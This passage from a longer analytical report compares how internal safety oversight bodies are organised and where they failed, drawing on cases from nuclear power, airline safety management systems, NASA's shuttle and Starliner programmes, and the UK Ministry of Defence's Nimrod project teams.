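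The same uncertainty applies to Hartlepool, which had permanent internal inspectors, like EDF's other stations. ONR still moved it to "enhanced regulatory attention" in March 2025 because of concerns about conventional health and safety, the number of incidents and the production of safety cases.

Sellafield, the large nuclear site in northwest England, shows that a company can have sound checking arrangements and still learn too slowly. In October 2024 ONR (2024) inspected internal assurance and challenge there, following up two earlier problems that it had closed, and gave a green rating. In December 2025 ONR inspected how the company learned from events that could have turned out much worse. ONR's *Sellafield* (2026) gave amber, the middle rating, on all three subjects inspected: incidents, management systems and general health and safety management. The second inspection was not about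 the internal inspectors, so it doesn't overturn the first, but internal assurance does little good if the company doesn't act on the findings.

### The American rule and Davis-Besse

American law deals more directly with money and deadlines. Criterion I of Appendix B to 10 CFR Part 50, the federal quality assurance rule for nuclear plants, requires that the people who check that safety-related work meets its requirements have enough authority and organizational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions are in place. They must report at a level that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations". Those responsible for the quality assurance program must also have direct access to whatever levels of management they need.

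Unlike ONR's guide, this is binding law, but it lets the company decide its own organization chart and doesn't require access to the board. It also covers less than the British committee does. A quality assurance auditor typically checks whether people did the work as specified, while ONR wants the nuclear safety committee to also look at matters such as staffing, outsourcing and safety culture.

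The Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, run by a subsidiary of the power company FirstEnergy, had a quality assurance department under this rule and also a company nuclear review board. In March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle discovered a cavity in the steel head of the reactor vessel. Boric acid in the plant's cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel. Only a stainless steel lining less than half an inch thick still held in the high-pressure water at that spot.

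The leak had left signs for years. Boric acid and rust clogged the radiation monitors' filters, which staff eventually had to change as often as every other day. Staff also had to repeatedly clean boric acid off the air coolers. During the refueling shutdown in 2000, workers found hardened, rust-colored deposits on the head, but the plant restarted before they had removed them all. Managers had repeatedly postponed cutting larger openings in the structure around the head, a change first proposed in 1990 that would have made the head much easier to inspect and clean.

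The quality assurance department audited the cleaning in 2000 and praised the engineers for their persistence in getting the head thoroughly clean. That conclusion was wrong, and neither the department nor the review board forced a proper inspection before the restart.

In its own 2002 investigation, FirstEnergy blamed a focus on production combined with doing the minimum that regulators required. In a separate review of the quality assurance department, the company concluded that its weak safety standards had affected the auditors too. This was a shared miss, a hazard that two checkers overlook for the same reason. The engineers had grown used to boric acid, and the auditors accepted the engineers' idea of a clean reactor head. Davis-Besse is also a good reason to be wary of matching oversight to the directors' appetite, since at this company that would have meant auditors who aimed only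 for compliance.

The external regulator did not make up for it. A Nuclear Regulatory Commission task force concluded in 2002 that the Commission, the plant and the wider industry had all failed to follow up adequately on earlier experience with leaks and corrosion. The Commission had asked vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by the end of 2001, then let Davis-Besse run until mid-February 2002. Its inspector general later found that it had done so largely to reduce the financial impact on the company, so being outside the company had not kept cost and schedule out of the Commission's judgment.

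FirstEnergy afterwards created a vice president for oversight, who reported to the president of its nuclear subsidiary and had access to the board's nuclear committee. This made it easier to bring problems to senior leaders, but the audit in 2000 had not reported any problem with the head. A recommendation from the Safety Directors Forum addresses that failure more directly. It says that when an incident or an outside inspector reveals a serious problem, the managers of internal oversight should work out why their own program had not found it first.

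## The safety office in airline safety management systems

An airline's safety office collects reports, analyses hazards and gives advice, but the managers who run the flights decide which risks to accept. The office works within a safety management system (SMS), the airline's organized way of finding hazards, controlling the risks and checking that the controls work. The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Safety Management Systems for Aviation Service Providers* (2024) advises operators to build the SMS into the way they already run their business rather than set up a separate system.

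### Who does what

The accountable executive is the senior manager who answers personally for the operator's safety. Part 5, the US regulation on these systems (eCFR, *Safety Management Systems*, 2025), requires this person to have final authority over the operation and to control its money and staff. An executive with that control can't claim that somebody else refused to pay for a fix. The accountable executive is often the chief executive or chief operating officer.

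Line managers own the risks in their departments. The director of operations owns the risks in how crews fly, and the director of maintenance owns those in how mechanics maintain the aircraft. Much more junior managers can also own risks. In one of the FAA's examples, the manager of a battery shop may accept risks there if she has the technical expertise.

The safety manager looks after the airline's safety management system (SMS). The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *AMC1 ORO.GEN.200(a)(1) Management system* lists the job's functions, which include helping to identify hazards, tracking whether managers carry out agreed fixes, starting internal investigations, reporting on safety performance and giving advice. The list does not include approving other departments' decisions. According to the guidance document *Safety Manager*, the safety manager may have to answer for faults in the SMS, but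 not for the safety performance of the whole organization.

### From a pilot's report to the review board

Suppose a captain is landing at an airport surrounded by hills. Air traffic controllers keep her high until late, so she has to descend steeply. At 1,000 feet, where her airline expects the aircraft to be at the right speed and on the right path, she is still too fast. Pilots call this an unstable approach, and it makes running off the end of the runway more likely. She abandons the landing, lands safely on her second attempt and files a report that evening.

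Part 5 requires a confidential system in which employees can report hazards without fear of reprisal. Some of her colleagues may have broken the airline's procedures by landing from the same position, and without that protection they would have good reason not to report it. The safety office removes her name and looks for similar cases. International standards require operators of aeroplanes over 27,000 kilograms to analyse data from their flights, although Part 5 does not. With that data, the office might find that unstable approaches are three times as common on this runway as elsewhere.

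The safety office takes the evidence to the director of operations, who is responsible for the risk. Together they estimate how likely an accident is and how bad it could be. The director might tell crews to slow down earlier, add the approach to simulator training, or stop landings there when the wind is behind the aircraft. Before introducing any of these controls, the airline has to judge whether the remaining risk would be acceptable. Part 5 also requires the airline to notify outside organizations that could help, in this case air traffic control.

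*Guidance on Organisational Structures* (Clark, Gray and Sorensen, 2009), written for a European working group, describes two committees that larger airlines may use for this work. The safety action group, made up of managers and front-line staff, works out the practical details. The safety review board, made up of department heads and chaired by the accountable executive, sets policy and allocates resources. The safety manager attends board meetings only as an adviser. If the director of operations wants to stop landings in a tailwind, for example, the commercial director may object because flights will be late, so the question goes to the board.

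Flight operations then carries out the board's decision by changing the procedure and explaining the change to its pilots. The safety office keeps watching the data. If unstable approaches are just as common three months later, the control has failed and the director of operations has to find another one.

### Where the rules place the safety manager

The international standard is Annex 19, from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. It binds states, which write their own rules for airlines and must notify ICAO if those rules differ from the standard. ICAO's *Adoption of Amendment 2 to Annex 19* (2025) sets 26 November 2026 as the date the latest changes start to apply. In the United States, Part 5 originally covered only airlines. FAA's *Safety Management Systems* (2024) extended it to other organizations, including charter and air-tour operators and some aircraft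 manufacturers. Existing operators and manufacturers newly covered by the rule have until May 2027 to comply.

| Rule or guidance | Route to the accountable executive | Combining posts |
|---|---|---|
| Annex 19 | Sets no reporting line and does not require direct access | Allowed if the duties do not conflict |
| Part 5 | Requires regular reports from the managers who support the SMS | An operator with one pilot doing everything need not designate anyone else |
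| FAA guidance, not binding | Recommends direct access for safety staff | A small operator may give the role to its operations manager |
| European air operations rules and guidance | Require findings on compliance to reach the accountable manager; expect periodic safety reports | One person may manage both safety and compliance monitoring |

Regular reporting, as in Part 5, is weaker than direct access because a quarterly report can pass through the director of operations, who may soften it, before the accountable executive reads it. US airlines must also have a full-time director of safety unless the FAA approves another arrangement, but the rule does not specify whom the director reports to (eCFR, *Management personnel required for operations conducted under part 121 of this chapter*, 2026). Neither Annex 19 nor Part 5 covers the safety manager's pay, appraisal or promotion, so an airline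 could comply with both even if its director of operations wrote the safety manager's appraisal.

European rules separate safety management from compliance monitoring, the auditing of whether the airline follows the regulations and its own procedures. The auditors also check the SMS, so a safety manager who carried out the audits would be auditing her own work. Under European guidance, auditors should have no responsibility for what they audit. One person may still head both functions, provided the accountable manager gives each enough resources.

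ICAO's supporting handbook, the *Safety Management Manual*, has favored a less direct route to the accountable executive. In the second edition, as Clark and colleagues described it, the safety manager would normally raise concerns through the two committees, with a "backdoor" line to the executive for rare use. This encourages departments to solve problems together, but a complaint about a department head may first reach a committee on which that person sits. The manual has since reached its fourth edition, according to ICAO's *Safety Management* page.

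Australia's regulator, the Civil Aviation Safety Authority (CASA), let operators have the safety officer report to the chief pilot with a formal line to the chief executive, or the reverse. CASA recommended reporting to the chief executive. That works better for the captain's report about the hilly airport, because the chief pilot may have written the procedure that crews are struggling to follow.

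Small operators often can't afford a separate safety manager. The FAA suggests adding the duties to the operations manager's job, but *Safety Manager* advises that whoever runs the SMS should not also have direct operational responsibilities. CASA's *Safety Manager Guide* (2021) also allows several small companies to use the same outside contractor. A contractor isn't responsible for the flights, but is on site less often and may worry about keeping the contract. Annex 19 used to link the permission to combine posts to an operator's size and complexity. The 2025 amendment dropped that wording, which leaves the ban on conflicts of interest as the main limit.

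Clark and colleagues sent a questionnaire to European airlines and received nine replies. Eight of the airlines had a safety department. Seven said the department was independent of operations, and seven said it reported directly to the accountable manager. This direct reporting line did not guarantee much regular contact, since only two airlines mentioned formal meetings between the department and the manager, one monthly and the other every three months. None of the airlines appeared to have a fully working program for managing risk.

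Nine replies from 2009 are too few to describe the industry, and because the survey did not compare the airlines' safety records, it can't show whether a better-placed safety office prevents accidents. Such a comparison would be hard because fatal accidents are rare and airlines that give their safety managers direct access probably differ from others in many ways. It would be more practical to compare an airline's rate of unstable approaches before and after it moved its safety office.

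### Why the office advises and does not approve

The FAA wants operational managers to accept the risks because they have the technical expertise and put the controls into practice. Safety staff may not know enough about every department to make the decision for it. The International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, likewise makes department heads, not the safety manager, responsible for safety performance. The concern is that managers could otherwise pass responsibility for their own risks to the safety manager. If she had to approve the new approach procedure, the director of operations might treat her signature as proof that it was safe and pay less attention to what crews reported afterwards.

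Because the safety manager only advises, the director of operations can listen to her doubts, accept the risk and change nothing. She can appeal to the accountable executive, but the executive also wants the flights to leave on time. Part 5 doesn't require the airline to explain such a decision to the FAA, whereas a British nuclear operator that rejects its safety committee's advice must explain why to its regulator. Airlines must keep records from their risk assessments and, on request, give the FAA evidence that their SMS meets the rules. An inspector might find the disagreement in those records, but probably only after deciding to look for it. A stricter rule applies to some aircraft manufacturers, which must send the FAA a summary of employees' confidential reports every six months.

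Managers can stay responsible for their risks even if the safety office has a veto. Managers in the US Navy's SUBSAFE program stayed responsible for their submarines even though a separate technical authority limited their options. Airlines also give some employees the power to stop work. At US airlines, the captain and the dispatcher must both be satisfied that a flight can operate safely, and some maintenance tasks need an inspector's signature.

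Those employees decide about one flight or one repair and have most of the relevant facts. A safety manager with a general veto would rule on work in every department, often knowing less about it than the people doing it. Advice is a reasonable default for most of these decisions. Advice is much less adequate when a department wants to relax a protection against a catastrophic failure, because the department gains the savings and may not see the harm for years.

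### Alaska Airlines Flight 261

Alaska Airlines relaxed a protection of this kind in the 1990s. On January 31, 2000, its Flight 261, an MD-83, crashed into the Pacific off California, killing all 88 people aboard. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Anacapa Island, California* (2002) traced the crash to the jackscrew assembly, in which a long threaded rod turns through a nut to tilt the horizontal part of the tail. The airline had not greased the assembly enough, so the nut's threads wore away and the pilots lost control of the aircraft's pitch.

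By 1996 the airline had lengthened the interval between greasings to eight months and the interval between wear checks to 30 months. This made a missed or careless greasing more dangerous and gave mechanics fewer chances to notice the damage. In September 1997, mechanics measured the wear on this aircraft at the maximum allowed. The next shift repeated the measurement, got a lower figure and returned the aircraft to service, and it crashed before the next check was due.

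Under today's Part 5, an airline would have to assess the risk before making such a change to its maintenance program. The safety office could ask for measurements of how fast the nut wore, and ask what would happen if mechanics missed one greasing. The director of maintenance would then have to answer those questions or openly accept the risk. This works only if the safety office learns of the change in time and the maintenance department has someone in charge. Alaska had not had a director of maintenance since 1998, and other managers were sharing the duties.

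The rule requiring US airlines to have a director of safety dates from December 1995, so creating the post was not enough to prevent the accident. After the crash, Alaska appointed a vice president of safety who reported to the chief executive, which made it easier for warnings to reach senior management. However, the crash is weak evidence that a poor reporting line had been the problem. The NTSB listed the longer intervals, the FAA's approval of them and the lack of a backup in the jackscrew's design as contributing factors, but its findings on the cause did not include the safety director's position.

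The NTSB's recommendations relied more on approval than on advice. The NTSB wanted an inspector to sign off each greasing of the jackscrew. It also wanted airlines to get written approval from the FAA's maintenance inspector, and agreement from the FAA office that certifies aircraft, before changing any maintenance interval that could affect critical aircraft parts. But the FAA had already approved Alaska's longer intervals, so another signature alone would have been a weak safeguard. The NTSB therefore asked for technical data to support each interval change, and for airlines to record the wear on each jackscrew and report it to the FAA.

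## NASA's safety organization between Challenger and Columbia

NASA's head of safety had more formal power than an airline's safety manager, who can only advise. From 1986 this official reported directly to the Administrator, who runs the agency, and the safety office signed the certificate that each space shuttle was ready to fly. The office was clearly independent on the organization chart, but when foam damaged the shuttle Columbia in January 2003, the safety staff left the decisions to the managers whose work they checked.

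### The silent safety program

NASA created the office after the loss of the shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing its crew of seven. Hot gas had leaked past the rubber O-rings that sealed a joint in one of its boosters. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, known as the Rogers Commission after its chairman, heard many hours of testimony before its members realized that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. The Commission titled its chapter on the subject "The Silent Safety Program". On the night before the launch, engineers from the booster's manufacturer, Morton Thiokol, had argued by teleconference that the joint might not seal in the cold. Nobody had thought to invite a safety representative, and the team that made the key decisions during the countdown did not include one either.

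Many safety staff worked for the people they were checking. At Marshall Space Flight Center, which was responsible for the boosters, the director of reliability and quality assurance reported to the director of science and engineering, who oversaw the development of the same hardware. At Kennedy Space Center, most safety offices reported to the supervisors who prepared the shuttles for launch. The Chief Engineer at headquarters, who had overall responsibility for safety, had a staff of 20. One staff member spent a quarter of their time on shuttle reliability and quality, and another spent a tenth.

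Reporting lines explain only part of the failure. In the first nine shuttle flights, engineers found one case of O-ring trouble in this type of joint. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, they found it on more than half of the flights. Wiley Bunn, the director of reliability and quality assurance at Marshall, told the Rogers Commission that his side had the data and that anyone who had put it together properly would have seen the pattern at once, but nobody had done so. A better reporting line would have made it easier for Bunn's office to object, but the office had not noticed the trend. Marshall had also been losing safety staff while the number of flights rose.

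The safety staff themselves helped to restrict the reporting of safety problems. In 1983 the director of safety at Johnson Space Center, which managed the shuttle program, proposed that the centers no longer be required to report most flight safety problems and trends to the program's managers. He later said the old requirements were not productive once the shuttle was in regular operation. Marshall then placed a formal launch constraint on six flights because of O-ring damage and did not tell the program's managers, although a separate rule required it to.

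### The office NASA created

The Rogers Commission recommended a safety office whose head would report directly to the Administrator. The office was to have "direct authority" for safety throughout NASA, enough staff, and independence from the agency's programs. Administrator James Fletcher set it up in July 1986, and it soon began studying problems such as in-flight anomalies and missing spare parts. But as the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003) later noted, the office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended. Johnson, Marshall and Kennedy each kept a safety organization that reported to the center's own director.

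In 1990 the General Accounting Office, which audits for Congress, found that the safety offices at NASA's centers got most of their money from the activities they oversaw, and it recommended central funding. NASA did not adopt the recommendation. In 1996 it began handing much of the shuttle's operation to a single contractor, which took over much of the safety work, and NASA cut its own mandatory inspections by more than half. In 1999 an assessment team again found that the safety organization wasn't independent enough. In 2002 a task force supported by the RAND Corporation proposed giving an independent safety body one of three "keys" to each launch. NASA and the contractor would hold the other two, so any of the three could stop a launch.

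### The structure in 2003

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) is the fullest account of how the arrangement worked by then. Headquarters set the goals of the safety programs, and program managers decided how to meet them. The shuttle program manager's own safety staff was one person. Program managers bought safety services from the centers, so a program short of money could buy less checking. The Board wrote that programs "sustain the very livelihoods of the safety experts hired to oversee them".

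A safety engineer at Johnson who wanted to know whether foam could break the panels on the front edge of a shuttle's wing would have needed the shuttle program to pay for a test. A calculation would not have settled the question, and her office lacked the means to do detailed analysis of its own. The program's managers already believed that foam was a maintenance problem. After the accident, the Board ran such a test, and the foam knocked a large hole in a panel. The Board thought that in a strong safety culture, NASA's safety experts would have had the authority to run such tests themselves.

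One manager at Johnson was both chief of the center's shuttle safety division and the shuttle program's manager for safety, reliability and quality assurance. He advised the program manager and also represented headquarters at critical points before a launch, when he ran a safety review. The Board objected that he was in effect providing an independent assessment of his own activities. The arrangement also meant that the head of safety at headquarters approved launches based partly on assurance from someone who worked for the program.

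Kennedy had gone further and moved its safety staff into the directorate that prepared the shuttles. The Board worried that inspectors there would become too familiar with the work they were checking. It conceded that the program's safety practices were effective on the shop floor, but its main complaint was about larger decisions. Deciding to ground the whole fleet because of foam requires someone who can disagree with the program manager, using evidence that did not come from the manager.

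### The safety staff during Columbia's last flight

Foam had hit shuttles before Columbia's last flight. In October 2002 a piece from the external fuel tank struck a booster, and managers did not classify the event as an in-flight anomaly. Only foam strikes with that label went into the program's problem database, so anyone who searched it for a trend would have found too few strikes. At the readiness review for the next flight, managers repeated earlier reasons for accepting foam loss. Nobody discussed the October strike at the review for Columbia's flight. Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, reread the reasoning while Columbia was in orbit and called it "lousy" in an email.

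Columbia lifted off on January 16, 2003, and about 82 seconds later foam hit its left wing. Analysts saw the strike on film the next day but couldn't see the damage. According to a NASA case study (2013), Bob Page, who chaired their working group, asked Wayne Hale, a senior shuttle manager, to find out whether the military could photograph the wing in orbit. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three such requests and at least eight missed opportunities to discover the damage. Rodney Rocha, who co-chaired the team of engineers assessing the debris strike, sent another of the requests to a manager in his own engineering directorate. Hale contacted the Defense Department, but Linda Ham, who chaired the mission management team, had the effort stopped after none of the colleagues she asked said the images were a requirement.

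According to Spaceflight Now, Ham later told reporters that no formal request for images had reached her. She also said that lower-level engineers had been free to object. Her first claim is compatible with the Board's account, since Rocha's request went up the engineering line and not to the mission management team. Her second is harder to accept, because the engineers had to show a safety problem before managers would get them the pictures that might have revealed it.

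The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) reports that safety staff knew people wanted images. On the seventh day of the flight, Michael Card, a manager in the headquarters safety office, discussed a possible request for them with Mark Erminger, who worked on shuttle safety at Johnson. Erminger said he had heard that the strike was "in-family", meaning within the range of earlier experience. Headquarters safety staff concentrated on "out-of-family" events, so a strike described this way was not an obvious case for them.

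Card also raised the matter with Bryan O'Connor, the head of safety, who held the post the Rogers Commission had proposed. O'Connor left it to the shuttle managers. A week later Card went to William Readdy, the head of human spaceflight. Readdy would accept images only if taking them did not interfere with anything else, and none arrived.

Other safety representatives took part in the engineers' debris meetings, the evaluation room that supported the flight and the mission management team, but the Board described them as largely silent in all three. The engineers estimated the damage with a computer model called Crater, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. The Boeing staff who ran it were new to this work and did not consult their more experienced colleagues in California. The Board found that the safety staff added no oversight to this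 analysis either. The engineers' 40-minute briefing was cut to a three-minute item for the mission management team, whose leader quickly concluded that the strike did not threaten the flight.

Columbia broke up on February 1 while returning to Earth, and its seven astronauts died. Images might not have saved them, though analysts working for the Board thought a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been feasible, at considerable risk, if managers had recognized the damage early. With Columbia already in orbit, the safety office needed the power to order images rather than to stop a launch, so the Board wanted an independent body that could intervene after a launch as well as before it.

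### Vaughan's explanation

In *Autonomy, Interdependence, and Social Control* (1990), the sociologist Diane Vaughan had already explained why NASA's overseers failed before Challenger. She compared the internal safety staff with the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. The panel was outside NASA's programs but mostly learned what NASA chose to show it. The internal staff were closer to the work, but NASA controlled their budgets, numbers and careers. Both also relied on the engineers they were checking to provide information and help interpret it.

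In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan argued that the engineers' own judgment had drifted. Each time a shuttle came home safely with damaged O-rings, the damage seemed more acceptable, a process she called the normalization of deviance. Safety staff who reviewed the engineers' finished analyses tended to accept the same conclusion. On her account, even a well-paid and well-protected reviewer could make this mistake in good faith, so it differs from cowardice or ordinary capture.

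Much of the Columbia evidence fits this. The Board wrote that shuttle safety staff had to choose between approving the program's analyses without question and arguing in committees where the other side nearly always had more information. Erminger's use of "in-family" is a good example of a safety official passing on an interpretation he had received from others.

O'Connor seems to have treated the image as an operational matter that belonged to the shuttle managers. Dependence on the program for information doesn't explain his decision, because Card had told him about the possible request and he did not need to understand foam to ask for a photograph. Funding doesn't explain it either, since he reported to the Administrator and did not depend on the shuttle program's money. Rocha and his colleagues had the technical knowledge and doubted the program's interpretation, but they could not get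 the pictures either. Better information would have helped the safety office only if someone in it was also prepared to overrule, or at least publicly challenge, the mission managers.

Vaughan testified at a hearing of the Columbia Accident Investigation Board and then helped write its chapter comparing the two accidents, so the Board's agreement with her does not independently confirm her argument. A history volume published by NASA (2006) noted her influence on the report. The chapter concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the institutional failure behind Challenger. The details of who paid and directed the safety staff support that conclusion independently of her theory.

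### What the Board recommended

The Board wanted NASA to transfer responsibility for technical requirements from the shuttle program to an independent technical authority, which alone could waive them. The authority would also analyse trends, decide what counted as an anomaly, and check for itself that a shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. Board member Stephen Turcotte said in an article by Warwick that the program should not decide its own margins.

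A separate recommendation was to give the headquarters safety office its own resources and direct line authority over everyone in the shuttle's safety organization. This went back to what the Rogers Commission had asked for in 1986.

The Board's third model, after Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE, was the Aerospace Corporation, a nonprofit that checks rockets for the US Air Force and writes a formal letter when it considers one ready to launch. The Board reported that 2.9 percent of launches with this check failed, compared with 14.6 percent of commercial launches. It did not adjust for the age or type of rocket, or for the Air Force's larger budgets, so the check probably explains only part of the difference.

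### What NASA built

NASA accepted the criticism. A NASA team reviewing what the Board's findings meant for the whole agency listed the lack of authority and independence in its safety and engineering organizations among the problems. The agency had already begun to set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center, based at Langley Research Center in Virginia, in 2003. The center, which headquarters funds, borrows specialists from across NASA, industry and universities to run its own tests and analyses of difficult problems. A safety official who doubts a model such as Crater can now ask people outside the program for a second opinion, which addresses the weakness that Vaughan and the Board had both described. The center gives advice and cannot stop a launch.

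In January 2005 NASA made its Chief Engineer the independent technical authority. The Chief Engineer issued warrants to senior engineers, each responsible for the standards of one system or discipline, such as structures. A program needed the warrant holder's approval to depart from a standard. This arrangement was close to the Board's design but lasted only briefly. The warrant holders were somewhat separate from the engineering departments at the centers, which had most of the people and laboratories. Michael Griffin, who became Administrator in April 2005, moved the authority into those departments.

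By 2007 NASA's rules provided for three technical authorities, covering engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medicine. Each runs from a chief at headquarters down to named people who work with the programs but are not paid from program budgets. Before a program manager can formally accept a risk to a crew, the relevant authorities must agree that it is acceptable, and the astronauts or their representative must consent. If an authority refuses, the dispute goes up both chains of command and can reach the Administrator.

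This is weaker than the sole power over waivers that the Board wanted, because the manager still decides and the Administrator can settle a dispute in the manager's favor. It is stronger than the advice an airline safety manager gives, because the program can't just note the objection and carry on. NASA also kept safety staff at the centers instead of putting them all under headquarters, but it gave the head of safety a say in choosing, appraising and removing the centers' safety directors. SpaceRef reported that the head of safety became co-chair of readiness reviews, where the chairs polled everyone in the room for unresolved issues.

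The new arrangement was soon tested publicly. In June 2006, at the review for the second flight after Columbia, O'Connor and the Chief Engineer, Christopher Scolese, refused to endorse the launch because foam might still come off part of the tank. Griffin decided to launch anyway, reasoning that a crew with a damaged shuttle could shelter on the International Space Station. The two men did not appeal because they saw the danger as mainly to the vehicle. The flight went well. O'Connor had deferred to shuttle managers in 2003 but now openly disagreed with the head of the agency. This change may have come from the new structure or just from the memory of Columbia.

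### Starliner

Boeing's Starliner test flight shows how the authorities worked about 20 years after the Columbia accident. The capsule took two astronauts to the space station in June 2024. Five thrusters failed as it approached, and for a time it could not move forward. NASA eventually brought the capsule back empty, and the astronauts came home on another company's spacecraft in March 2025. In February 2026 NASA published an investigation and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category.

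The safety staff spoke up this time. According to The Space Review, Russ DeLoach, the head of safety, said before the decision that he was concentrating on "combating organizational silence" even if it slowed things down. Nobody had formally dissented yet, because nobody had proposed a decision. NASA then chose the more cautious way home.

The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) quoted interviews in which people told the investigators that they remembered yelling in meetings. Some felt they had to show the capsule was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to show it was safe. The Board had criticized the same reversal of the burden of proof in 2003. Scientific American reported that staff outside the program and Boeing felt excluded from data. The investigators also described a "reluctance to challenge Boeing's interpretations" (quoted by Roulette) and connected it with fears that the company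 might leave the program. NASA was relying on a contractor to interpret the evidence, much as the overseers Vaughan described had relied on NASA's engineers.

The investigation named three root causes: NASA had taken a hands-off approach early in the program, Boeing had done inadequate systems engineering, and the program had accepted more risk because it wanted two companies able to carry crews. These causes concern how much NASA knew and what it wanted, not the technical authorities' reporting lines or pay. An authority with good formal protection can still be weak in its knowledge and priorities.

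The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel criticized NASA for never declaring a mishap or a "high-visibility close call" while Starliner was in orbit. A declaration would have given NASA's safety office more responsibility for the investigation, according to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*. Panel member Charlie Precourt said that without one, it was unclear for far too long who owned the risk and who could make decisions. Before launch, the panel had asked how responsibility was divided, and NASA had assured its members that everyone understood, The Spokesman-Review reported.

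Labeling the foam strike "in-family" helped keep it from the headquarters safety office in 2003, and the lack of a declaration had much the same effect with the thruster failures in 2024. The Board had tried to prevent this by having the independent authority decide what was an anomaly. SpaceQ's *NASA faces structural and budgetary challenges in low Earth orbit* reported that the panel now proposes instead to require a prompt declaration after any anomaly that affects the safety of a crew or spacecraft. This would leave managers less room for judgment, though somebody would still have to decide whether a failed thruster affects safety.

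NASA's summary of the panel's 2025 report lists technical authority among the agency's biggest challenges, along with staffing, budgets and the way it buys spacecraft. Under the Starliner contracts, NASA bought a transport service and had less access to the design than if the vehicle had been its own. SpaceQ also reported that the panel warned that experienced staff were leaving at a rate not seen in years and that the workforce was likely to fall to about 15,000 by the end of 2026, the smallest since 1960. An engineer whose pay does not depend on the program can refuse to approve a thruster, but she needs the test data and enough colleagues who can interpret it. In June 2026 NASA and Boeing were still working through the investigation's findings, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA, Boeing committed to Starliner-1 launch despite unclear timeline* (2026), and the next flight will carry no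 crew.

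## The Ministry of Defence's integrated project teams and the Nimrod loss

NASA kept a separate safety organization after Challenger but let the shuttle program pay for much of it. Britain's Ministry of Defence went further after 1998 by putting the people who supported each type of military aircraft into one team, whose leader was responsible for both the budget and airworthiness. In September 2006, a Nimrod managed under this system caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people aboard died.

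*The Nimrod Review* (2009), an independent inquiry led by the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, blamed the loss partly on the reorganization. But the ministry had also cut budgets, fought two wars and kept an old aircraft flying past its retirement date, so it is hard to tell how much the merged roles contributed.

### From functions to projects

In an organization arranged by project rather than by function, the engineer, the buyer and the accountant who work on the same aircraft all report to the same manager, instead of each reporting to someone in their own profession.

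The 1998 Strategic Defence Review, the new government's reassessment of the armed forces, explained why the Ministry of Defence wanted integrated project teams. Separate organizations had decided what equipment was needed, bought it and maintained it. They dealt with each other at arm's length, which made it hard to balance time, risk, cost and performance. For instance, one office could save money on an engine that another office would then pay to repair for 30 years.

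The ministry's answer was the integrated project team, which brought together military, technical, purchasing and logistics staff, along with suppliers except while they were competing for the contract. The team leader could trade time, risk, cost and performance against one another within set limits, and would normally need formal approval only twice in a project. The ministry admitted that success wasn't guaranteed and that much would depend on the quality of the leader.

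The consultants McKinsey had recommended integrated project teams in a February 1998 report. Haddon-Cave (2009), in the chapter *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, lists the benefits McKinsey expected from its proposals as a whole. Buying equipment would take 30 to 45 percent less time, and the equipment's lifetime costs would fall by 30 percent. Better purchasing and a leaner procurement office would save between £218 million and £391 million a year. The ministry itself first estimated that it would save about £2 billion on acquiring equipment. Haddon-Cave agreed that reform was long overdue.

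Moore and Antill (2000) were sceptical, asking in the subtitle of *Integrated project teams* whether the teams were the ministry's "new hot potato". The National Audit Office's *Implementation of Integrated Project Teams* (2002) was more positive, and found that the ministry had successfully moved about 10,000 people into some 130 teams in 18 months. Most team leaders told the auditors they had enough authority to manage their projects, but four-fifths said they couldn't recruit the people they needed. The ministry had also staffed the teams according to existing posts, which did not necessarily match the size or difficulty of the work.

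The Nimrod team belonged to the Defence Logistics Organisation, which the ministry formed in April 2000 by merging the support organizations of the army, navy and air force. The Nimrod, a patrol and reconnaissance aircraft developed from the Comet airliner, had entered service in 1969. Group Captain George Baber led the team during the period covered here. He had to manage its engineering, spares, contracts, money and staff, and keep the aircraft available for operations in Afghanistan and Iraq.

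Baber's authority over airworthiness came from a letter of delegation, by which a senior officer passes this responsibility down. The letter he received in November 2003 strongly emphasized the logistics organization's program of change and savings, and it dealt with airworthiness in the last of its 31 paragraphs.

Each team also needed a project engineer responsible for good engineering practice, safety and airworthiness. A team leader who was a qualified aeronautical engineer could choose to do this job as well, and Baber did. If a safety problem needed money that he, as team leader, wanted to save, there was no separate project engineer to argue for spending it. Haddon-Cave thought the decision to combine the jobs was too important to leave to the team leader, although this was standard practice at the time and Baber seemed well suited to both.

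### The checks above the team

The RAF had already grouped different specialists around particular aircraft before 1998. In the 1990s, "multi-disciplinary groups" managed the airworthiness of aircraft and airborne equipment, and Haddon-Cave describes them as forerunners of the project teams. They differed from those teams mainly in their reporting chain, which ran through senior officers to the Chief Engineer RAF. Strict rules prevented two neighboring posts in that chain from both going to non-engineers.

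Haddon-Cave lists ten ways the ministry weakened this system between 1998 and 2006. Four of them removed or reduced an outside check on the team.

| Check | What it provided | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Chief Engineer RAF | A three-star officer responsible for assuring the airworthiness of every RAF fleet | The ministry abolished the post and title in 2000 |
| Full airworthiness audits | Five officers permanently visiting the groups and sampling their actual decisions | Full audits became rarer and did not properly return until late 2005; those in between concentrated on procedure |
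| Inspectorate of Flight Safety | An independent directorate that could inspect anywhere in the RAF | A joint-service center absorbed it in 2002 and could audit only as far down as the command headquarters |
| Two-star level of delegation | A senior officer between the team leader and the four-star chief, with a personal duty to check how the leader used the authority | The ministry removed this level on 1 April 2005 |

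(The stars indicate rank. A two-star officer in the RAF is an air vice-marshal, two ranks above a group captain.)

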